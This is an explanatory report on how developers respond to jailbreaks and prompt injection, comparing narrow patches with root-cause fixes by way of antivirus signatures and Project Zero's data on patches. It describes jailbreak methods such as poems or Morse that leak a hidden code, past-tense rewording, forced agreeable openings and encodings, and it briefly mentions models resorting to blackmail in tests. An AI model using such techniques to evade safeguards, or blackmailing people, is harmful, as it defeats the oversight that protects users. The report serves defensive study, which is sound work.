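# Patching Known Jailbreaks Versus Fixing the Underlying Failure in Deployed AI Models

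## What a fix can change in a deployed AI model

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do what its developer built safeguards to prevent. No chatbot on the market resists all jailbreaks, and outside researchers, users and the developers' own testers keep finding new ones. A developer can respond to each report with a signature-style patch or a root-cause fix. A signature-style patch recognises and blocks the known attack, or close copies of it, but leaves the underlying flaw in place. (The name comes from antivirus programs, which recognised malicious files by characteristic fragments of code called signatures.) A root-cause fix changes the training, the data or the design of the system to remove or weaken the flaw. Developers face the same choice with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, and the model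 follows them as if the user had given them.

Where a developer makes a change is an unreliable guide to whether it patches a known jailbreak or fixes the underlying failure. Classifying filters as patches and retraining as a cure is often wrong, and understanding why requires some knowledge of a deployed chatbot's parts.

### The parts of a deployed chatbot

The language model is only one part of the product that people use. A user's message usually passes first through an input filter, often a safety classifier, which is a separate model that blocks inputs or outputs it classifies as harmful. The software then combines the message with the system prompt, standing instructions that the developer writes and the user normally does not see. Both go to the main model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An output filter then checks the reply.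 If the chatbot can also take actions, such as searching the web or sending email, tool permissions determine which ones it can take. Account rules govern who may use the service and what happens to people who abuse it.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes most of these parts in one company's chatbot. When staff find a harmful pattern, they can change the reward models used in later training or edit the system prompt of a deployed model. Classifiers monitor conversations as they happen. If one flags a user as possibly trying to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the system prompt for that user. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it prepared a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. In severe cases it closes the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar combination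 of trained refusals, classifiers and after-the-fact detection for the Astra model, with a stricter boundary on cybersecurity help for accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

These parts overlap. For example, a classifier that triggers an extra instruction is a filter that works through the system prompt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company merged its input and output filters into one because attackers had learned to make the model answer in code words. Such replies look harmless unless they are read alongside the request that set up the code. The same system's first check, which takes little compute, uses the main model's internal activity, so the filter is not fully separate from the model.

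### How quickly and cheaply each part changes

The system prompt is the quickest thing to change because it is text. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on a Friday, recognized a problem by Sunday, and changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Nobody had attacked the model, but a developer responding to a jailbreak would use the same two measures.

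A prompt edit can also be very small. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, recorded how xAI corrected its Grok chatbot in July 2025 after Grok gave its surname as Hitler. The company added a few sentences telling the model not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them. It later added three words to the instruction so that it would also apply when users asked for the search.

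Restoring old weights is fast only because they already exist, and producing new ones takes much longer. OpenAI says it fine-tunes the model on ideal answers, uses reinforcement learning to make highly rated responses more likely, and then runs safety evaluations, hands-on checks by experts and a trial with a small share of users. GPT-4o had gone through five major updates of this kind in roughly its first year. A developer who alters the weights to stop one jailbreak also has to check the rest of the model's behaviour again, because changes can interact. In the April episode, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone seem to have produced the flattery when OpenAI combined them. Retraining can still bring large gains. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI credits new training techniques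 for the improvement.

Filters fall somewhere in between, depending largely on how the developer built them. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, so changing its policy requires new examples and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a classifier that instead reads a written policy each time it judges a message, so the developer can change it by editing the policy. This kind of classifier is slower and more expensive to run, and OpenAI found that one trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it.

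Two examples from 2026 suggest that retraining a filter takes weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that was ready in under three weeks and blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases, but flags more harmless coding requests than the old one. To loosen the biology filter on the same model, the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining.

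Filters also require extra computation for every message. Anthropic's first classifiers of this type increased computation by 23.7%, and the later version adds about 1%. OpenAI has used as much as 16% of total compute for safety reasoning in some launches. Safeguards also produce false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked. Anthropic's later classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of live traffic, a low rate that still adds up to many refusals for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

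Tool permissions and account rules are mostly ordinary software, and a developer can switch off a tool or close an account at once if the switch already exists. Users then lose whatever the tool or account let them do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C recommends that a model have only a party's privileges while it processes text from that party. A chatbot would then have no access to privileged tools while reading email from strangers. Adding this rule to an existing product sold to manage people's inboxes could mean redesigning it.

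Account rules range from warning one user to imposing measures that affect everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists identity checks and withdrawing public access among the possible responses to a jailbreak. These measures need preparation too. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and it suspended the model for all users.

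### Exploit and vulnerability

Computer security has long distinguished stopping an attack from removing a flaw. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) applied this distinction to a failure in ChatGPT, which output passages of its training data when they had it repeat a single word. When they announced the work, they defined a vulnerability as a flaw in a system that someone could attack, and an exploit as an attack that uses the flaw to do harm.

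Their example was a website that inserts whatever a visitor types in the username box into a command written in SQL, the language programs use to communicate with databases. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run it and delete a table of customer records. The site's owner could install a firewall that blocks any request containing the deletion phrase. That stops this attack, but an attacker can get the same result with other wording. The owner could instead rewrite the site to send the command and the visitor's text separately, a method called parameterised queries. The database then treats the text as a value and doesn't run it, whatever it contains.

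The researchers said ChatGPT was vulnerable because it had memorised part of its training data and a prompt could make it stop responding like a chatbot. Asking it to repeat a word was one exploit, and others might look very different.

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection misleads people about prompt injection, because language models have nothing that corresponds to a parameterised query. A model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to favour the instructions or mark the document as data, and both help, but neither creates the strict separation that a database enforces. David C expects that prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely has. CNAS makes the related point about jailbreaks that models learn from examples when to answer and when to refuse, and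 no model generalises from them perfectly.

If that is right, a root-cause fix in a language model will usually reduce the vulnerability but rarely eliminate it. Developers can also change the system around the model. A developer who cannot stop an email from manipulating a model may still be able to remove the model's ability to send money, which would prevent theft as completely as a parameterised query prevents SQL injection.

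### Where a fix sits and how far it reaches

The researchers pointed out that OpenAI could easily stop the repeated-word attack by training the model to refuse such requests or by filtering them out. Only training would change the model's weights, but either fix would patch the exploit and leave the memorised data in the model.

So there are two separate questions to ask about any fix. One concerns location: which part of the system did the developer change? The other concerns reach, meaning how far from the reported attack the fix still works. Reach comes in roughly four degrees:

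- The exact text. The fix stops the reported prompt and perhaps trivial variations on it. Anthropic compares uploaded images with a database of known child abuse images in much this way, and there it makes sense, because the file itself is the thing to stop.
- The technique. The fix stops the same trick in new words or with a different forbidden request. The Fable 5 classifier that blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases reaches at least this far.
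- The class of techniques. The fix stops a family of related tricks, including members nobody has reported yet. Anthropic's merged filter aims at attacks that link request and reply in hidden ways. In tests with human attackers it cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, which is a real gain and well short of closing the class.
- The cause. The fix removes or weakens whatever made the attack possible, so that unrelated-looking attacks on the same flaw fail as well. Parameterised queries do this for databases.

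The reach of a fix is easy to confuse with the breadth of the attack. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published in July 2026, Anthropic scores breadth by how many distinct targets or tasks one technique works on. A universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks many different forbidden requests, is at the top end. A developer can stop a great many harmful requests at once by blocking the text of a universal jailbreak, but the fix still has the shortest possible reach, and a reworded version of the jailbreak may unlock all of those requests again.

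An invented example shows how little location settles. An online shop runs a chatbot whose system prompt contains a discount code, so that the bot can tell customers whether the code they have typed is valid. The bot must not reveal the code. A customer gets it anyway by asking for a poem that spells it out, and tells the shop. The shop could respond in any part of the system, narrowly or broadly:

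| Part changed | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Block the customer's message word for word | Block any message that seems to be after the code |
| System prompt | Add a line forbidding poems that spell out the code | Take the code out, and have a separate program check what customers type |
| Main model's weights | Train on refusals of requests for such poems | Train on many unlike ways of asking for confidential text |
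| Output filter | Block poems that spell out the code | Block every reply that mentions discounts |

If the shop picks the narrow retraining, it changes the model itself, but the next customer can still get the discount code by asking for it in Morse. The bot may also become reluctant to write innocent poems. The crude output filter would probably block the poem, and the Morse too if it recognises a discount code in dots and dashes, but it would also block answers to honest questions about the summer sale. The code would still be in the system prompt, and a reply that got past the filter could reveal it. Only removing the code from the prompt fixes the cause, because the bot then has no code to reveal, and the shop can do this without changing the weights.

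Both surprising cells of the table have real-world examples. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company changed a model's weights to counter particular attacks. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find prompt injections that worked on its Atlas browser agent, retrained the agent with priority on the attacks it was failing to resist, and rolled out the updated model to all Atlas users. OpenAI hopes this will also make the agent more robust to other attacks, and it may well do so to some extent, but the announcement gives no figures for attacks unlike those used in training.

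At the other extreme, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. A filter that broad catches many jailbreak techniques nobody has thought of yet, because most of them still end in a question about biology. It also caught queries from students and doctors, and the August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

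The developer has to choose a fix for each failure. A quick fix may stop the harm the same day, while a deep one may take months or may not exist. Everyone outside the company, from customers to regulators, has to work out which fix the developer chose. They can't tell by trying the reported prompt again, because any of the eight changes in the shop's table should make the poem request fail.

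## What antivirus signatures and incomplete software patches showed

Security companies have chosen between blocking attacks and removing flaws since the 1980s, much longer than chatbot developers have. Antivirus firms mostly blocked attacks, because they did not own the operating systems that viruses infected. Software makers could remove the flaws in their own products but often blocked only the attack that someone had shown them.

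### How a virus signature works

A computer virus infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered, into them. A scanner searches files and memory for the virus's signature, a short run of bytes. In the early 1990s, human experts chose each signature by hand, a process Kephart described in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, a 1994 IBM paper. An expert translated the virus into readable instructions, worked out how it attached itself to other programs, and picked 16 to 32 bytes that every copy would contain and that legitimate programs probably would not. This took hours or sometimes days. Even the best experts sometimes chose badly, and the scanner then flagged clean software. Kephart thought a false positive could do more harm than the virus, because users might delete good programs or give up on antivirus software.

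Kephart, in *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, a 1995 IBM patent, automated the choice:

1. Run the virus on an isolated machine stocked with decoy programs, so that it infects them and produces more samples.
2. Compare the samples and discard whatever differs between them. Discard stored data as well, such as text and numbers, because it changes more easily than instructions do.
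3. Treat every run of bytes of a chosen length in the remaining code as a candidate. The length is usually between 12 and 36 bytes.
4. Estimate how likely each candidate is to turn up in ordinary software, using a large collection of clean programs.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest estimate, as long as it is below a set threshold.

The fourth step needs some mathematics. A particular run of 20 bytes will probably never occur in the clean collection, so a direct count would give zero for almost every candidate. The software instead counts much shorter strings and combines them. For a string of three bytes, A, B and C, the estimate is

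p(ABC) ≈ p(AB) × p(BC) / p(B)

If AB accounts for one in 1,000 of all pairs, BC for one in 2,000, and B for one in 100 of all single bytes, the estimate for ABC is one in 20,000. The software estimates longer strings in the same way. The estimates were poor as absolute probabilities, because real programs contain longer patterns than this method captures, but they ranked the candidates well.

The scanner could also accept near matches, so a signature might catch a slightly altered virus. Allowing more mismatched bytes would make it flag clean programs more often, and users set that balance in the patented design.

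The vendor then had to send the signature to its customers, typically in a monthly update. Many customers ran antivirus software that was more than a year out of date. Kephart pointed out that the Internet worm of 1988 had reached hundreds or perhaps thousands of machines in less than a day.

### Viruses that changed themselves

In 1994 there were about 2,000 known viruses for DOS, then the main PC operating system, and two or three new ones appeared each day. In *Biologically inspired defenses against computer viruses*, Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues (1995) put the rate at more than three a day and wrote that human analysts could only just keep up. Kephart had found that the total fitted an exponential curve, which would reach 10 million by January 2000. He told readers to be very sceptical of that projection, but noted that virus writers were already circulating a menu-driven toolkit for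 making new viruses.

Virus writers also learned to make each copy of a virus look different, most simply by scrambling it with a key that changed from copy to copy. IBM's scanner could still recognise a virus scrambled with simple keys, because it looked for relationships between bytes that stayed the same under every such key. Similarly, if a cipher moves each letter along the alphabet by the same amount, "CAT" becomes "DBU" with a shift of one and "ECV" with a shift of two, but the gaps between neighbouring letters stay the same.

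More elaborate viruses, called polymorphic, carried a mutation engine that rewrote parts of their code with each infection. In *Automated Extraction of Polymorphic Virus Signatures using Abstract Interpretation*, Chaumette, Ly and Tabary extracted the signature from the engine. Their signature is a grammar, a set of rules describing the forms the virus can take. For one subclass of these viruses, they report no missed detections and very few false positives. A signature extracted from a single sample covers a whole family of variants, but a virus with a different engine would need a new signature.

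Other tools could catch viruses that nobody had seen before because they did not need samples. Integrity checkers warned users when a program file changed, and activity monitors warned them when software did something typical of a virus. But these tools interrupted legitimate work so often that users learned to ignore the warnings. They also usually could not identify the virus, which was necessary for repair. By the mid-1990s, many vendors sold them together with scanners.

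One general method targeted a trait that viruses could hardly do without. A virus that breaks its host program is soon noticed, so most viruses kept all of the host's original bytes somewhere in the infected file, which an ordinary software update does not do. IBM's software stored a short fingerprint of each clean program and, if the program later changed, checked whether it could rebuild the original from the new file. In laboratory tests, this caught over 99% of infections by viruses that preserved their hosts. It worked only for programs fingerprinted while clean, and by 1997 many new viruses were spreading in documents instead, where IBM's detection rate was 65%.

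Antivirus firms kept combining these methods, but attackers still got past them. In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, the maker of Norton AntiVirus, told the Wall Street Journal that antivirus was "dead" and estimated that it caught about 45% of attacks. Symantec was then moving into services for detecting and responding to break-ins, so Dye had a commercial reason to be pessimistic about antivirus. The company kept selling antivirus software, which still stopped many common attacks cheaply.

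### Cohen's proof

No amount of engineering could have produced a perfect scanner. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can identify every virus without error. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gave the argument in a few lines, and Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, presented theoretical results of this kind in a journal, together with experiments and proposed defences. The proof works by contradiction:

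1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly answers whether that program infects others.
2. Someone else can then write a program, P, that contains a copy of D. When P runs, it first applies D to P itself.
3. If D answers that P is a virus, P stops and infects nothing. If D answers that P is not a virus, P infects other programs.
4. In the first case, D has called a harmless program a virus. In the second, D has cleared a real virus.
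5. D gives the wrong answer about P in both cases, so it is not perfect, which contradicts the first step.

The argument has the same form as Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running.

A different detector might classify P correctly, since P defeats only the detector it contains. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) presents Cohen's theorem alongside a stronger one, that undetectable viruses exist. These viruses can change into forms that contain a copy of the detection program, and no error-free algorithm can detect all their forms.

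Both results rule out perfect detection, but they leave room for a lot of useful work. A detector can avoid missing any virus if it is allowed false positives, for example by flagging every program. It can answer "don't know" in hard cases, or it can catch nearly all the viruses that people actually write, few of which resemble P. People can also remove the conditions that a virus needs. A computer on which no program can modify another is safe from infection even if its scanner is bad. Cohen turned to detection because preventing viruses might be infeasible if people wanted to share programs widely.

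### A learned detector with one general weakness

Machine learning offered a way to catch new viruses without writing a signature for each. The security company Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge from many features of a file whether it was malicious. In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian firm, showed that they could get malicious programs past it without changing the malicious code, by adding text from a popular video game to the end of the file.

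According to SC Media, a security news site, the weakness arose because Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of approved software, perhaps to prevent false positives. The network had learned to treat text from the game as strong evidence that a file was safe. In Skylight's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance disputed Skylight's claim of a universal bypass and found a 50% success rate in its own tests. Even at that rate, an attacker with little skill who tried several files could expect some to get through.

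Cylance distributed a fix three days after it learned of the problem. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), Cylance added checks for tampering with a file's features, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. These changes went further than a signature-style patch against Skylight's strings. Cylance said it had fully remediated the vulnerability.

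The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, was less optimistic. It expected the fix to stop the reported strings and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly exploit the remaining features. Researchers had repeatedly fooled similar networks in face recognition and self-driving cars, and the centre saw over-reliance on particular details as a common weakness of machine learning. It had not tested the repaired product and knew of no public evidence on whether program files were as easy to manipulate as images. It advised keeping signatures and hand-written rules alongside the learned detector.

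A signature fails against one altered virus at a time. Cylance's network failed in the same way on many unrelated malicious programs because the same bias affected how it judged all of them. Replacing signatures with machine learning removed the need for a sample of each virus, but it also gave attackers a new vulnerability to exploit.

### Patches that stopped only the demonstrated attack

Software makers are in a better position than antivirus firms because they can correct the flawed code itself. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, has examined how thoroughly they do so, using evidence from zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a patch is available.

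Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, calls a patch correct if it prevents all exploitation of the vulnerability, comprehensive if the vendor has applied the fix everywhere it is needed, and complete if it is both. Stone found that vendors often closed only the route to the flaw that a sample attack had used.

Attackers repeatedly exploited the same kind of flaw in Internet Explorer, even after Microsoft issued patches. The browser's old script engine failed to keep track of certain variables, so it could free memory that a web page was still using. Attackers exploited this in 2018. In September 2019 they used the same kind of flaw through a different function, and Microsoft's first patch did not stop the original demonstration of the attack. Microsoft issued a second patch in November. By January 2020 the attackers had another version, which needed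 only small changes to the code that triggered the flaw. Google attributed all the attacks to the same group, which had reused its exploitation method each time.

Another case involved a Windows program that helps older applications print. An attacker could send it a message that made it copy data to any place in memory. After Microsoft patched this in 2019, an attacker did the same thing with a different type of message. Microsoft's next patch, in June 2020, replaced the memory addresses in the message with offsets, which are positions counted from a starting point, but the attacker could still choose harmful values. Stone reported this with a working demonstration in September. In January 2021, Microsoft addressed the cause with a patch that checks that every copy stays inside the memory set aside for the message, whatever values an attacker sends.

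Project Zero's counts suggest that such cases were common. Stone (2022) covered the first half of 2022, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) the whole year:

| Period | Zero-days that attackers used | Variants of earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| January to mid-June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The rise from 2020 to 2022 doesn't prove that patches got worse. Google notes that defenders may have become better at recognising variants, or attackers may have used them more. The counts also leave out attacks that nobody detected. Not every variant resulted from a narrow patch. Developers of WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, fixed one flaw in 2013 and accidentally undid the fix in 2016, and attackers used the flaw in 2022. But at least eight of that year's 17 variants closely resembled zero-days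 that defenders had already seen attackers use in 2020 or 2021.

These figures are shares of attacks, and attackers look for the patches that failed. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, considers the pattern consistent with attackers taking the path of least resistance. So the share of all patches that fail is probably lower. *When Patches Fail* (2025), by Netlas, a company that sells internet-scanning tools, quotes research in which 15.5% of security patches needed a further fix.

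More recent figures give totals but not the share that were variants. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Browser makers had spent years adding defences that make whole classes of flaws harder to exploit. Charrier and colleagues think the drop suggests these defences work, although attackers have also become better at hiding.

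Incomplete patches continued after Project Zero's counts. In May 2025, researchers at a hacking contest in Berlin broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, by combining two flaws. According to Netlas, Microsoft patched both on July 8, about seven weeks after the demonstration. By July 18, attackers were exploiting versions of the flaws that got around both patches. The attackers reached the same underlying logic by other routes and could run their own programs on a server without logging in.

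A complete patch can be hard to write. Stone acknowledges that protecting users quickly can conflict with fixing everything. Deeper fixes can also introduce new flaws. After Project Zero found a way around a Chrome patch, the developers replaced it with a more cautious one, which created another vulnerability. Stone recommends that vendors find the underlying flaw, search for similar flaws elsewhere, and let the person who reported the problem examine the proposed patch before release.

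### How well the comparison fits chatbots

Signature-style patches are weak in all these fields because attacks are easy to vary. Toolkits made it easy to produce new viruses, and some of the attacks in Stone's review became new zero-days after a change of one or two lines. Rewording a jailbreak takes even less skill, because a virus writer has to keep the program working after each change, whereas a language model can usually follow a request despite misspellings, paraphrase or translation. Jailbreaks are also harder to detect. Twenty bytes of machine code from a virus are unlikely to occur in a clean program, but a jailbreak may consist entirely of ordinary sentences, so a text filter that tolerates much variation will soon block innocent messages. The same problem limits filters that software generates from reported jailbreaks, much as IBM generated virus signatures.

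Defenders in both fields also lose time between the first attack and the fix. A new classifier can take weeks, as Anthropic's did for Fable 5, and people can copy a prompt in far less time. Copying can also help defenders. In the 1990s, an informal international group of collectors, many of whom worked for antivirus companies, shared new viruses with each other, so one sample soon reached several vendors. Google found that separate attackers increasingly discover the same zero-day vulnerability, so a fix for one attack often breaks another attacker's exploit. If many jailbreak users rely on the same few prompts, even a narrow patch may stop a large share of them for a while.

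The comparison is weaker on control of the system, because a chatbot developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once. The developer loses this advantage if it has published the model's weights, because people can keep running the old version. An antivirus vendor had to persuade millions of customers to install each update. Phone makers have a similar problem. In 2022 a researcher reported a flaw in a graphics chip used in Android phones. The chip's designer, ARM, released a fix in October, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in November, but Android did not include the fix in its security updates until the following April.

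A developer that hosts its own model can also see the attacks, because jailbreaks arrive as text on its servers. Security researchers, by contrast, often have to reconstruct an exploit from traces on a victim's device, and some phone attacks leave no visible sign. Subject to its privacy rules, the developer can search past conversations for a known technique, test a proposed filter on real traffic before switching it on, and use successful attacks in the next round of training. It still has to recognise the attacks, and an effective jailbreak may look like an ordinary conversation.

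Keeping the filter on a server also helps. Skylight found the weakness in Cylance's product by closely studying its detection engine and model, and the program in Cohen's proof contains a full copy of the detector. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot has to send it guesses instead, and the developer may notice and close the account. Cohen's proof also does not apply directly to jailbreak filters. A chatbot limits the length of messages, so the number of possible messages is finite. If people could agree on which ones to block, a perfect list would exist in principle. It would be far too long to write out or check, so developers still need imperfect filters.

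A language model differs from ordinary software most in that it has no line of code to correct. Microsoft's final patch for the printing flaw compares each copy with the size of the message, and a programmer can read the check and confirm that it covers every message, but no one can yet read a model's weights and confirm that it will refuse every request of a certain kind. The developer can only try many attacks and measure how often they succeed, and so cannot meet Stone's standard of a correct patch, which allows no exploitation at all, for most jailbreaks. A comprehensive patch is just as hard to define, because nobody can list all the places in a model where a similar flaw might be.

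Cylance's experience is therefore a better guide than Microsoft's to what happens when a developer repairs a model. Cylance could make the known attack fail and similar attacks harder, but it could not show that the general weakness was gone. A repair to a model may also not last as long as a repair to ordinary software. The WebKit fix held until a programmer changed the relevant code three years later. Retraining a language model can have side effects, so a fixed jailbreak may start working again after an unrelated update.

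## Working out what failed and how serious it is

A jailbreak report is usually a transcript or screenshot of an answer the model should not have given, which is evidence of one exploit. Before choosing a fix, the developer has to find out what made the exploit work and how much harm it could do. Neither predicts the other, since a deep flaw in training may first show up in a rude poem, while a filter left off by mistake could let through instructions for a weapon.

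### Reproducing the attack

The developer first tries to reproduce the attack under the reporter's conditions, with the same model version, system prompt, tools and earlier conversation. Model outputs are partly random, so a single attempt is weak evidence. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it once will probably see a refusal, but an attacker who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. Even a jailbreak that works 14% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of failing 20 times in a row.

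The developer also has to check which system produced the answer. In June 2026, soon after Anthropic released Fable 5, a jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots as proof of having "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some answers had not come from Fable 5. Such mix-ups are easy because the product passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which may then answer them.

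Someone must then judge whether the answer is harmful, since a model can produce an answer that sounds confident but is nonsense. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. Every apparent success went through a second, independent judgement. The online shop whose chatbot put a discount code in a poem can easily check whether the code works by entering it at the checkout.

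### Reducing the prompt and varying it

Jailbreak prompts accumulate unnecessary text because people copy them and add whatever seemed to help. To find the part that matters, a tester deletes one piece at a time, runs the remaining prompt several times, and leaves the piece out if the success rate doesn't drop. Programmers shrink bug reports the same way. Two pieces may have the same effect, in which case deleting only one makes no difference and both look useless. Deleting both together lowers the success rate, which shows that the prompt needs at least one of them.

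The tester then changes one feature of the shortened prompt at a time:

| Change | If the attack still works | If it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the trick and ask plainly | The safeguards did not cover this request in the first place | The trick matters, and the remaining tests can show why |
| Reword the trick | A filter that looks for the original text will have little effect | The attack depends on particular words, so a narrow block may hold for a while |
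| Swap in a different forbidden request | The technique is broad, perhaps a universal jailbreak | The gap probably concerns one topic |
| Use another language or format | The weakness is not specific to the original format | Training or filters probably cover that format badly |
| Drop the earlier conversation | A single message is enough | The safeguards may be judging messages one by one and missing the build-up |
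| Try another company's model | The models may share a cause | The cause may lie in this model or its filters |

Suppose the shop's bot refuses to give the code when a customer asks plainly, but gives it in a poem and in Morse. The bot has then learned to refuse direct questions about the code and little else, so training it to be cautious about poems would not fix the underlying failure.

The report that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 provides a real example. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and described it to The Atlantic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Testers gave the model deliberately insecure code. It refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code, and they then carried out some further steps by hand. The code was the same both times, so the model's response depended on how the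 request was phrased.

That could be a flaw in the safeguard, because it seems to respond more to how people describe a task than to what the answer would let them do. Moussouris thought the model was working as intended, since fixing code is what defenders need it for. Testing can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what the developer had already decided the safeguard should block. Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5 classify fixing simple or already identified code flaws as benign use, and finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find as high-risk use, which the classifiers should block. Between them is a low-risk category that Anthropic often blocks anyway as a safety margin.

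### Finding the layer that let it through

A successful jailbreak has got past every layer that should have stopped it. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, notes that testing each safeguard separately locates its weaknesses more precisely. For a jailbreak, this means running the prompt through the input filter alone, then through the main model with its filters off, and then running the model's reply through the output filter.

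If the input filter catches the prompt in this test but missed it in production, the filter probably wasn't running on that route or had a different threshold. This is an ordinary software fault and the easiest kind to fix. If the filter misses the prompt and the unfiltered model refuses it, something in the product, such as the system prompt or a document the model read, may have changed the model's behaviour. If the model answers and the output filter passes the reply, the tester can translate the reply into plain language and submit it again. If the filter blocks the plain version, the disguise had hidden the content from it, but if it still passes the reply, it has probably not learned that the content is harmful.

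Outsiders can do some of this too. Anthropic notifies Fable 5 users when a classifier blocks a request, so they can tell a block from a refusal by the model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index for comparing models, also looks at whether refusals came from the model or its API.

The result rarely points to a single faulty layer. When an attack has passed three layers, fixing any one of them would stop it, but the easiest to fix may not have the most serious flaw.

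### Two causes from 2023, and what later work changed

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two general reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request so that refusing conflicts with the other two aims. For example, once a model follows an instruction to begin its reply by cheerfully agreeing, a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

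They called the second cause mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training doesn't extend to everything the model can do. A model learns from a vast range of text, including rare languages and codes, but its safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary language. It may therefore understand a request that is out-of-distribution, or unlike its safety examples, without having learned to refuse it. The researchers found that GPT-4 could read an encoded request that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, so its greater ability had created a new vulnerability.

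They supported the first explanation by showing that the attack worked less often when they changed only its opening, from a cheerful one to a neutral greeting. They also found that Claude v1.3 resisted the role-play jailbreaks they had collected, probably because Anthropic had trained it against that type. But other attacks still succeeded on all 32 of their main test requests.

Later experiments have mostly supported both ideas. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changed the first few words of a reply, which helps explain why forcing a friendly opening works. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that the gaps in coverage could include ordinary rephrasings as well as exotic codes. Rewording harmful requests as questions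 about the past raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, with 20 attempts allowed per request.

Wei and colleagues were explaining failures of safety training. The largest change since 2023 is that many attacks on AI products now also have to get past separate classifiers. A classifier doesn't follow instructions, so competing objectives apply to it only in that its developer also wants few false positives. The coverage problem applies fully, because a classifier also learns from examples. CNAS describes a method that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026 to gradually find gaps in a system's safeguards using only its outward responses. Prompt injection also works because instructions and data aren't separated.

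The two causes can also be hard to tell apart. A model that fixes insecure code after refusing to review it might be giving too much weight to helpfulness, or its safety training might have included few requests phrased as repairs. Prompt tests make one explanation more plausible, but confirming it usually requires changing the training and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this to find out why its models resorted to blackmail in tests.

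### Anthropic's severity scale

Software companies have long rated flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent in June 2026, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 report was. The draft scale that Anthropic wrote with partners and published in July, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), covers only cybersecurity and has four axes:

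- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Unreliable output lowers the score if it takes an expert to pick out the parts that work.
- Breadth: how many targets or offensive tasks the technique works on, with a score of 0 if it works on only a single vulnerability.
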